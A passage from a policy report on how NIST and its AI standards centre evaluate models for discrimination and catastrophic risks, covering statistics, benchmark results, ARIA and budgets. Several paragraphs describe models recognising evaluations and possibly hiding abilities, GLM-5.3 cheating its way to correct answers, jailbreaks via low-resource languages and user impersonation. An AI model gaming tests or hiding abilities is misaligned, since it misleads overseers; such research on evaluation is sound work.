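Uplift studies are also difficult because both the models and the baseline keep changing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report this as a recurring problem in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, based on interviews with 16 people who have experience of such studies. If a search engine starts to put AI-written answers above its results, for example, the group "without AI" has access to some AI, and the measured uplift shrinks even though the model is just as capable. Participants also get better at using AI, so last year's novices may not represent this year's.

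*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a framework from social science with four requirements. The statistics must support the conclusion, the model must have caused the difference, the tasks must represent the ability in question, and the result must hold outside the trial. The paper adds a fifth requirement, that researchers should report enough for others to repeat and verify the work. The Active Site trial did well on the requirement about causation because it assigned people at random. It is less certain that its result would hold outside the trial, since a real attacker might have more time, more money or some training.

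The US government is drafting its own guidance. On 24 November 2026 the centre released the first public draft of SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until February, so the recommendations may still change. Anyone who wants the centre to look beyond security threats can use this period to ask for methods that would also measure other effects of AI on people's performance.

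### What a clean record proves

Many safety tests check for rare failures, such as a model giving dangerous help it should refuse. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and the model never fails. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. The probability of no failures in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

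Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick way to get the same answer. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular model, since it means 100 failures in a million requests.

Small test sets are much less reassuring by this standard. The centre's test of cyber security refusals has 30 malicious requests, and a model that refused all 30 could still have a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. The same applies to tests of abilities. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of exploit on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. This shows a large gap between the models, but Kimi K3's success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%.

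The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the model will face in use. A tester learns little more from three hundred rewordings of ten requests than from the original ten. Attackers keep rewording a request until something works and then share it, so their requests are not a random sample. A tester should therefore report the bound as applying only to the kinds of request tested, and use red-teaming to look for other kinds.

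### The centre's evaluations in 2026

The centre had examined DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July and included some newer American models in its comparison. These are the July scores, in per cent.

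| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
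| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Three mathematics tests, lowest to highest | 95.5–98.6 | 95.7–97.1 | 95.7–97.3 | 96.4–100 | 95.0–99.5 |

The choice of stand-in changes how models rank, even within one field. Mythos Preview was clearly best at writing exploits, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on the hacking puzzles. An agency that ran only one of these tests could misidentify the most dangerous model.

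The centre combined the tests using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. On the centre's scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

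The centre concluded from these scores that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap had appeared to be about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. The centre's figure is more credible because the centre had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and the cyber ability of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

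The July report also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused when the centre gave it ten exploit-writing tasks with no obviously criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, these findings show only how easily it can be misused through prompting. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

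Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was stronger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the centre assessed it in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that comparison. Irregular, a security research firm, also found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

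The centre's published tests measure hacking ability fairly directly, but not the ability to help make weapons. The science benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning. The biology safeguard test scores whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is right. A model could therefore do badly on it by confidently giving useless instructions. A new chemistry benchmark, DualChem, may help fill part of this gap. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale, a data and AI company, built it through a partnership with the centre to help government agencies judge the risk from models.

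### How the tests go wrong

The largest weakness of these tests is that nobody can compare the scores with the harm itself, so testers have to argue that the test is a close enough substitute. The simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a path for the attack. UK AISI and the centre concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it a way in. That conclusion is fair, but the test does not show how the model would do against a grid operator with a security team. NIST has warned that the people running many AI evaluations do not say precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurements are valid.

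Weak prompting can make a model look less able than it is, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks an ability. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until the centre used a prompt that Z.ai had written. The centre also tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, which it attributes to differences in prompts, computing budgets and the software that lets a model use tools. Such errors are a nuisance in an ordinary product comparison, but in a danger test they could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The centre reduces the problem by first reproducing some of the developer's own results and by switching off the outer layer of safeguards on American models when it measures ability.

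Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked them to tell the two apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, or hide an ability. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will do either, but it makes good test results less informative. Running more trials of the same kind does not help, because the model can recognise those too.

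Cheating can cause the opposite error, where a model scores well without having the ability being tested. Irregular caught GLM-5.3 doing this (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Testers therefore have to count the correct answers and also read the record of how the model reached them.

Benchmarks quickly become less useful for comparing models. In the July report, every model scored at least 90% on four of the nine tests, so those tests barely distinguished the models. In the May report, mathematics counted for a fifth of the overall score even though every model scored at least 90% on all three mathematics tests. Public questions can also leak into a model's training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 34 points behind on the private PortBench. Leaked answers could explain the difference,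 or PortBench may require skills that DeepSeek's model lacks.

Findings also go out of date. On 17 July, the centre published its conclusion that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before, and within a week the centre and UK AISI had found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. An agency that takes a month to produce each report needs to keep some staff free to test new models so that its warnings stay current.

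Keeping questions secret helps a test stay useful for longer but makes its results hard to check. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench for faulty tasks or see whether the biology questions are sensitive. Even a public test can produce different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in the centre's 17 July report and 24% in the joint report six days later. Outsiders can see this difference only because both scores were published.

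A testing body can keep its questions private and still publish its method, the number of tasks and the margin of error, and let a second body run its own tests. UK AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and found it four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The model matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, as the centre had found, but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer attacks. This second check was possible because anyone can download GLM-5.2. With an unreleased American model, the developer decides who gets access, and most outsiders have to take the result on trust.

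## What the two kinds of test can share

People who audit hiring tools and people who test models for hacking ability run into many of the same problems. Their samples are too small, their scores can measure the wrong thing, and systems behave differently outside the laboratory. If a public body could solve some of these problems once for both harms, it would save money, which NIST is short of. But even if two tests use all the same statistical methods, we may learn nothing from one about what the other measures.

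### Deciding what a score means

Both kinds of test can easily use the same procedure to check construct validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates it with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, asking whether solving them captures all the components of reasoning and only those components. An auditor can ask the same two questions about interview rates. These rates leave out people who never saw the job advertisement, so they don't capture all of the discrimination, and a gap between groups may partly reflect differences in qualifications. The questions also apply to a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits. It leaves out the work of getting into the network, and a model that has memorised the answers can score well without the skill.

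The two kinds of test can share questions more easily than answers. Lane (2024) points out in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper written for NIST, that a standard for measuring bias might apply to every sector, while the case for a particular measure would differ between, say, hiring and farming. A standards body can therefore give all its testers one checklist, but it needs someone who knows recruitment to fill it in for a hiring tool and someone who knows power grids to fill it in for a cyberattack.

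Leaked test questions are a problem for both kinds of test, but with opposite effects. A tester will probably overestimate the danger of a model that has seen the answers to a hacking benchmark, and underestimate the harm of one that has seen the answers to a fairness benchmark. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups asked NIST to address leaks in civil rights testing specifically, because a model can do well on existing benchmarks without being fair.

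### Sampling and uncertainty

The letter responded to AI 800-2, the centre's draft guidance on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft groups its advice into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Most of the advice in the last two groups should apply to tests for both discrimination and catastrophic risks, since testers have to record the prompts and report a margin of error in either case.

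AI 800-3, which the centre and ITL published together in February 2026, covers the statistics in more depth. According to NIST's *New Report*, it distinguishes two measures that testers often report as one number: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

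Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly and gets the other 40 right half the time, so its average is 80%. The scores vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, which gives a variance of 0.06 between questions, and the model is inconsistent on the hard ones, which gives an average variance of 0.10 within questions. If the tester asks each question ten times, the standard errors are:

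- benchmark accuracy: √(0.10 ÷ 1,000) = 1.0 percentage point
- generalized accuracy: √(0.06 ÷ 100 + 0.10 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

The 95% margins are therefore about 2 points and 5 points. Asking the same questions a million times would shrink the first margin almost to zero, but the second would stay near 5 points, because the tester would still have only 100 questions. So two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when the tester cannot tell which is better at that kind of question.

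For both harms, people usually care about the wider population of cases, beyond those tested. A job applicant whose CV was not in the test wants to know how the tool treats people like her. A grid operator wants to know about flaws in its own software, which are not among the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. In each case the tester needs more varied examples, and repeating the old ones is a poor substitute.

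AI 800-3 also recommends a statistical model, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates the two sources of variation separately. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies, but when a question was repeated, their answers were more consistent on the penguin tasks. The averages don't show this difference in consistency, which matters for both kinds of test. An inconsistent hiring tool can give different decisions to two people with identical CVs, and an attacker refused by an inconsistent safeguard can get through by asking again.

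Testers on both sides can also get more precise results by pairing scores. An auditor who scores the same CV under two names can subtract one score from the other, so that the strength of the CV largely cancels out. A security tester can do the same by running two models on the same set of tasks. Pairing has a limit, though, because generalized accuracy is still an average. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman of the centre's staff, lists how to separate worst-case performance from average reliability as one of the questions testers have yet to answer.

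### Red-teaming

Whatever kind of harm it is looking for, a red team needs access to the model, a log of every attempt and a rule for what counts as a failure. The centre's automated search for attacks on AI agents could in principle also look for wording that makes a housing assistant send Black and white buyers to different neighbourhoods.

A single success proves more in a test for catastrophic risk than in a test for discrimination. If a specialist gets a model to write a working exploit once, the model can do it. But an auditor who gets a housing assistant to recommend a poor neighbourhood to a Black buyer has to repeat the request many times, changing only the buyer's race, before calling it discrimination. So a red team can find suspected discrimination, but a disparity test has to follow it up.

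The teams also need different expertise. Someone who can find a flaw in a browser may not know which questions estate agents use to steer buyers. A shared office can train both groups and keep their records, but it can't replace one with the other.

### ARIA, a programme for both

NIST's most direct attempt to test for different harms with one method is Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which ITL launched in 2024. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing for each application. Testers use scripted prompts to check that it works as promised, red-teamers try to break it, and field testers use it as ordinary people would.

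The pilot replaced sensitive subjects with harmless ones. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for guarding private data or dangerous material. In Meal Planner, it had to respect people's diets and allergies, which stood in for performance gaps between groups of users. The third scenario, Pathfinder, tested whether the application invented travel facts. Schwartz and colleagues reasoned that people try to extract a secret in similar ways whether it is a plot twist or something sensitive, so the method would also work for sensitive subjects.

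Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations entered seven applications. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. The plan for the full programme was hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers.

NIST (2025) counted a guardrail as broken if the application released forbidden content or withheld content it should have given. Including the second condition is valuable because a safety test that checked only for leaks would give a perfect score to an application that refused everything. Seven annotators read 508 dialogues, and in the first round of 964 annotations on whether a guardrail was broken, they marked 111 as impossible to determine.

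NIST combined the judgements and the testers' questionnaires into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published these three examples.

| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the worst of the three levels, so it follows the logic of a danger test. Averaging the levels would have cut application C's score from 6.30 to 4.16. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task and the scores have no margins of error.

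The levels picked up different problems. Application B looked fairly good on scripted prompts, but its field testers found it unhelpful and incomplete. Application C scored poorly on the script but much better with users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems the annotators saw, or that the script may have been unrealistic. The script consisted of eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and a patient with coeliac disease.

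This is decent evidence for using several methods, but very little evidence about discrimination or catastrophe. The published scores cover only validity and reliability, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. They do not compare groups of users, and 19 field testers would have been far too few for such a comparison. The pilot also ran only in English.

The stand-ins let volunteers test a system safely, but someone still has to show that a score on the harmless task predicts a score on the serious one. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons but seldom to withhold sitcom spoilers, so a model could leak spoilers and still guard dangerous information well. An allergy is also a poor substitute for race. A user states an allergy and expects the application to act on it, whereas a job applicant may never mention race and wants it to have no effect.

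The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day event, part of ARIA's work, in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, where about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST did not publish the results, so neither the people concerned with AI discrimination nor those concerned with catastrophic risks could learn from them.

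The plan scheduled a full evaluation for spring 2025. The pilot report came out in November 2025. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. ARIA thus seems to be turning into a method for other organisations to use.

### Field tests with real users

Field tests help detect discrimination because they include the people who decide what to do with a system's output. If Rite Aid had tested its face recognition in a few shops, it could have counted how often staff in each neighbourhood confronted the wrong customer. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*) that human testers can also reveal effects that nobody knew to look for.

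For catastrophic risks, the nearest equivalents are uplift trials and monitoring for misuse after release. Keller and colleagues class both kinds of work as measuring real-world outcomes, and ask how to measure a safeguard's effect on those outcomes. The shared skills are recruiting participants, protecting them and choosing a comparison group. A body that learns these skills by testing a benefits chatbot will run a better biology trial, but it will still need biologists.

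### Documentation, incidents and hidden data

Documentation is probably the easiest part to share. ARIA asked each team to describe its base model, its changes to that model, its data, its safeguards and its own tests. An auditor needs the data description to see who is missing from the data, and a security tester needs the list of safeguards to know whether the score comes from the model or from a filter around it. NIST has also been preparing "zero drafts", which are early texts for international standards, on AI testing and on documenting models and datasets.

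Incident reports for both kinds of risk can also share a common core, covering which version of a system failed, what it did, who noticed and what happened next. After an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, other developers could have used such a report to decide which containment to check. One serious near miss is worth acting on even if it never happens again. Discrimination is harder to recognise from a single report, so an incident database has to collect many similar complaints and record which group each complainant belongs to. Staff can use these complaints to choose a system for a disparity test, but they cannot calculate the disparity from them because the database doesn't include how many people the system treated properly.

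NIST also has a new platform for keeping test data secret, called AI Technology Evaluation, which opened in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists it among ITL's programmes. Data owners submit a private dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data. The platform started with three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish scores with their uncertainty and eventually to host hundreds of tests.

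NIST's evaluation platform does not yet test for discrimination or catastrophic risks. In its first tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* describes the public safety task as a test on events in video. But the platform's design would suit tests for both harms. A group of employers could supply past hiring decisions without giving applicants' details to developers, and a security agency could supply hacking tasks that no model has trained on. NIST intends to make the platform secure enough for sensitive but unclassified government data. However, the platform relies on volunteers, and employers have little reason to volunteer evidence of their own bias.

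### Where the methods part

The largest differences concern the purpose and handling of a test more than its arithmetic.

| Choice | Discrimination | Catastrophic capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Result wanted | Average gap between groups | Worst outcome a capable attacker could get |
| Thing tested | Deployed system, with its users and data | Bare model, often with outer safeguards off |
| Testers | Affected people and auditors | Specialists in hacking, biology or chemistry |
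| Results | Public, by product and group | Often restricted |
| Timing | Mostly after release, and repeatedly | Before release if possible |

These differences are tendencies, and there are exceptions. NIST tests face recognition algorithms outside any police force, and the centre publishes its reports on Chinese models. One team can sometimes do both kinds of test despite the differences, since a tester can save the individual results once and calculate both an average and a worst case from them.

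It is harder to set one publication rule for both kinds of test. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents from a non-profit that had sued for them. There are good reasons to keep a working recipe for an attack secret, but they do not apply to error rates by race. A body that kept both secret would make its discrimination tests nearly useless to the people they concern.

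### When one safeguard affects both harms

Safeguards provide the best evidence that each kind of test is incomplete without the other, because the same filter can fail to stop an attacker and also work badly for a group of ordinary users.

Language is the clearest case. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. Fewer than 1% of the requests got harmful help in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79%.

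A fairness tester would call this a disparity, since Zulu speakers had a less safe product, and a security tester would call it a hole, since anyone with translation software could use it. It would barely show in an overall average. If one request in 1,000 is in Zulu, and the failure rates are 1% in English and 53% in Zulu, the combined rate is only about 1.05%. Breaking results down by group, as disparity tests routinely do, is therefore also a good way to find the route an attacker would choose. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the test is cheap to repeat on newer models. AI 800-3 used a multilingual benchmark to study differences in accuracy between languages, and testers could apply the same statistics to refusals.

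Filters can also stop the wrong people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) varied the biography of an imaginary user and found that GPT-3.5 refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user seemed to be young, female or Asian American.

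The chatbot result is also a security problem, because an attacker can pretend to be the kind of user the model trusts. But the result doesn't show how often the model wrongly refused legitimate requests. To measure that, a tester could use harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a network administrator asking how a known attack works, and vary the user while keeping the request the same. One set of paired requests, half harmful and half harmless, would give the rates of missed attacks and wrongful refusals for every group. This would apply ARIA's two-sided rule to a serious subject.

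Fixing one problem can worsen another. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce bias, harmful output or false statements. Some combinations of method, model and target had severe side effects on other behaviour. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that training models on human preferences, a common safety method, improved their moral judgements but increased their stereotyping. Both papers used fairly small open models, so the size of these effects in the largest systems is uncertain. The findings are still reason enough to rerun the misuse tests after a developer reduces bias, and the disparity tests after it tightens a safeguard.

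On this evidence, the methods complement each other much more when testing safeguards than when testing raw capabilities. An auditor can infer almost nothing about how a model ranks CVs from its ability to write exploits. The studies also come from outside researchers, so although they show that joint tests can find more failures, they don't show that a public body would choose to run such tests.

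### General tests and particular settings

Civil rights groups' deeper worry about sharing methods is that a general test can be technically excellent and still miss the harm. NFHA tried out the AI 800-2 draft by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when choosing what to measure, and that the guidance had to cover civil rights at that stage because careful testing later might not make up for the omission. Existing housing benchmarks mostly did not test for steering. Automated scoring missed invented answers and faulty prompts that staff found only by reading the raw data.

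The groups therefore asked for tests of unequal treatment and unequal outcomes wherever a model helps make high-stakes decisions, along with human review, red-teaming and field tests. They also wanted NIST to treat discriminatory output as a form of "worst-case behavior". This request borrows the language of danger testing, and it is somewhat persuasive because a model that is fair on average could still steer buyers badly in one city.

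The counterargument is that nobody can write a separate test for every setting. In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST says that no single metric can cover all of AI and that it cannot study each application itself, so it should work where the need is greatest. AI 800-2 covers only automated benchmarks, and the centre expects to write guidelines for other methods. In August 2026, NIST released a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation". ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations use to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

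General tests also have an advantage for some dangers. A model that can write exploits for a widely used browser threatens millions of users, whatever their employers do. But the setting still matters for these dangers, as the simulated network without defenders showed, so the objection applies to them as well as to discrimination.

The reply is persuasive about cost but less so about who will do the work. If each organisation designs its own test, racial steering will be tested for only if a landlord's software supplier chooses to look for it. International guidance will not prompt the supplier to look, because the best-practice document that NAAIMES published in July 2026 deals largely with capability evaluations. NIST could answer much of the objection by building public tests for a few settings where the law already forbids discrimination, such as housing, lending and hiring, and by asking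 that every general report name the groups and settings it left out. AI 800-3 already contains the statistical methods for those tests, but NIST would still have to pay for housing specialists, realistic cases and people to read the answers.

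## Dividing money, staff and attention

One agency has to fund tests for both housing discrimination and hacking ability from the same budget, and the people concerned about each problem suspect that the other group is getting money that should go to their own tests.

### What would count as proof

Suppose an agency spends $20 million a year on tests for discrimination and $10 million on tests for catastrophic risks. A year later it spends $20 million on each. Catastrophic risks now take a larger share, but this is crowding out only if the discrimination tests would otherwise have grown. A simple ratio measures the effect:

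displacement = (what discrimination work would have received − what it did receive) ÷ growth in catastrophe work

If the agency had planned to give discrimination work $23 million but spent the extra $3 million on a new hacking team instead, the displacement is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Each new dollar for catastrophic risks took 30 cents that had been planned for discrimination work, even though the discrimination budget never fell. A displacement of zero means no crowding out, and a negative figure means growth in one kind of work brought in money for the other. The same ratio can measure how much new spending on discrimination displaces work on catastrophic risks.

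Nobody can observe what discrimination work would otherwise have received. The best substitute is a record of money or posts being moved from one team to the other. Without one, an investigator can check whether the teams share a budget, and whether one team lost more than other programmes that faced the same cuts. If discrimination work and the agency as a whole both shrink by 10%, general cuts are the more likely explanation.

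### NIST's AI budget

The US government's fiscal year 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The AI figures below come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the laboratory totals from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Those totals exclude local projects that Congress added to the budget.

| Fiscal year | All AI work | The centre | Other AI work | All laboratory programmes |
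|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $51.0 million | no figure | no figure | $857.2 million |
| 2026 | $56.0 million | about $11 million | about $45 million | $843.9 million |
| 2027, president's request | $73.0 million | about $27 million | about $46 million | $729.2 million |
| 2027, House bill | no figure | no figure | no figure | $725.4 million |

This table is hard to extend back to 2021 because NIST rearranged its research budget for the 2027 request and earlier requests used three broad headings, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST's new AI line goes back only to 2025, so it omits the years when NIST wrote the AI RMF and set up AISI, when any crowding out might have begun. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for AISI in fiscal 2024.

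Two years later, the ceiling was still $10 million. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to the instructions quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST's own figures are each about $1 million higher. If the centre's money was part of the $55 million, Congress in effect reserved at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work.

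The administration's 2027 request would give the centre all the new AI money except an adjustment for inflation. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models, and $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST's other AI work would stay at about $46 million in cash terms, so any crowding out within the AI budget would mean forgone growth rather than a cut.

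The administration proposed to cut $145 million from nine research programmes outside AI, including $53 million from basic measurement science, $30 million from quantum research and $20 million from biotechnology. The centre's $16 million increase equals 11% of that sum, so it can explain only a small part of the cuts.

NIST's actual budget for 2026 shows a similar pattern. Core measurement work lost $57 million, while quantum research gained $28 million, biotechnology $16 million and AI $5 million. If these increases came at the expense of measurement work, AI accounted for the smallest part.

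NIST also left about a quarter of its AI money uncommitted in 2025, committing $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had. A team whose disparity test went unfunded that year might have lacked staff or permission to hire, but NIST as a whole had not run out of money for AI.

NIST does not publish a figure for work on bias, so spending on disparity tests could have halved or doubled since 2023 without changing any number in the table. The line for "other AI work" covers everything from deepfakes to documentation standards. The figures also leave out work that other agencies pay NIST to do, and they don't show how staff divide their time.

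### How much the centre needs

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger centre, estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Doing all of them would cost at least $84 million a year, while a limited centre that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million. IFP puts the current budget at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

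The largest single item in the $84 million is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Another $13.7 million would pay for monitoring AI progress and running the tests, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and foreign bodies, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would go to computing, contractors, managers and other support. IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. None of the tasks it priced is a test for discrimination.

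The estimate may be too low for the tasks it covers. IFP expects the centre to build most of its tests early and use them for many years without major changes. But models already score nearly full marks on several of the centre's benchmarks, so staff will probably have to keep replacing these tests. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

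For other programmes, the source of the money matters more than the amount. The centre would need another $69 million to reach IFP's figure. If Congress adds it to NIST's budget, no other programme has to lose funding. But IFP also suggests that NIST's leaders could shift money within the agency's research account, partly because the centre's work overlaps with ITL's. NIST's other AI work costs about $45 million, so moving all of that money to the centre would still leave it $24 million short. A transfer from ITL's AI programmes to the centre would be clear evidence of crowding out.

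The effect of extra funding matters more than the size of a programme, and NIST gives one estimate of that effect. It expects the centre to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the extra $16 million and four without it, or about $4 million for each additional report. The cost per test is lower because the money would also pay for tests that the centre never publishes. NIST gives no comparable figure for discrimination.

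Congress may not follow any of these proposals. For fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the whole agency, and Congress provided more than twice that, partly because of the local projects. For fiscal 2027, the House bill would give the laboratories slightly less than the president requested. Lawmakers were still negotiating after the November elections, under stopgap funding that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

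### Staff and expertise

Money is of little use without people who know how to run the tests. NIST has had three public disputes over staff and outside experts since it founded AISI, and each affected a different kind of expertise.

In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to pay for outside research. They complained that NIST had not announced an open competition for the money, and that research on AI safety was often self-referential, with too little criticism from other experts. They questioned how NIST would obtain expertise on catastrophic risks, but did not show that the money would otherwise have gone to fairness research.

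The second dispute concerned leadership. In March 2024, the news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on loss of control, and that some had threatened to resign. According to its anonymous sources, they feared that his ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people prioritize catastrophic risks, would damage the institute's objectivity. In April, the Commerce Department appointed him as the institute's head of AI safety. At the same time, it named Rob Reich, a political theorist, as a senior adviser and Mark Latonero, a specialist in AI and human rights, as head of international engagement. So the institute hired experts from both sides, but it put someone from the safety side in charge of testing models.

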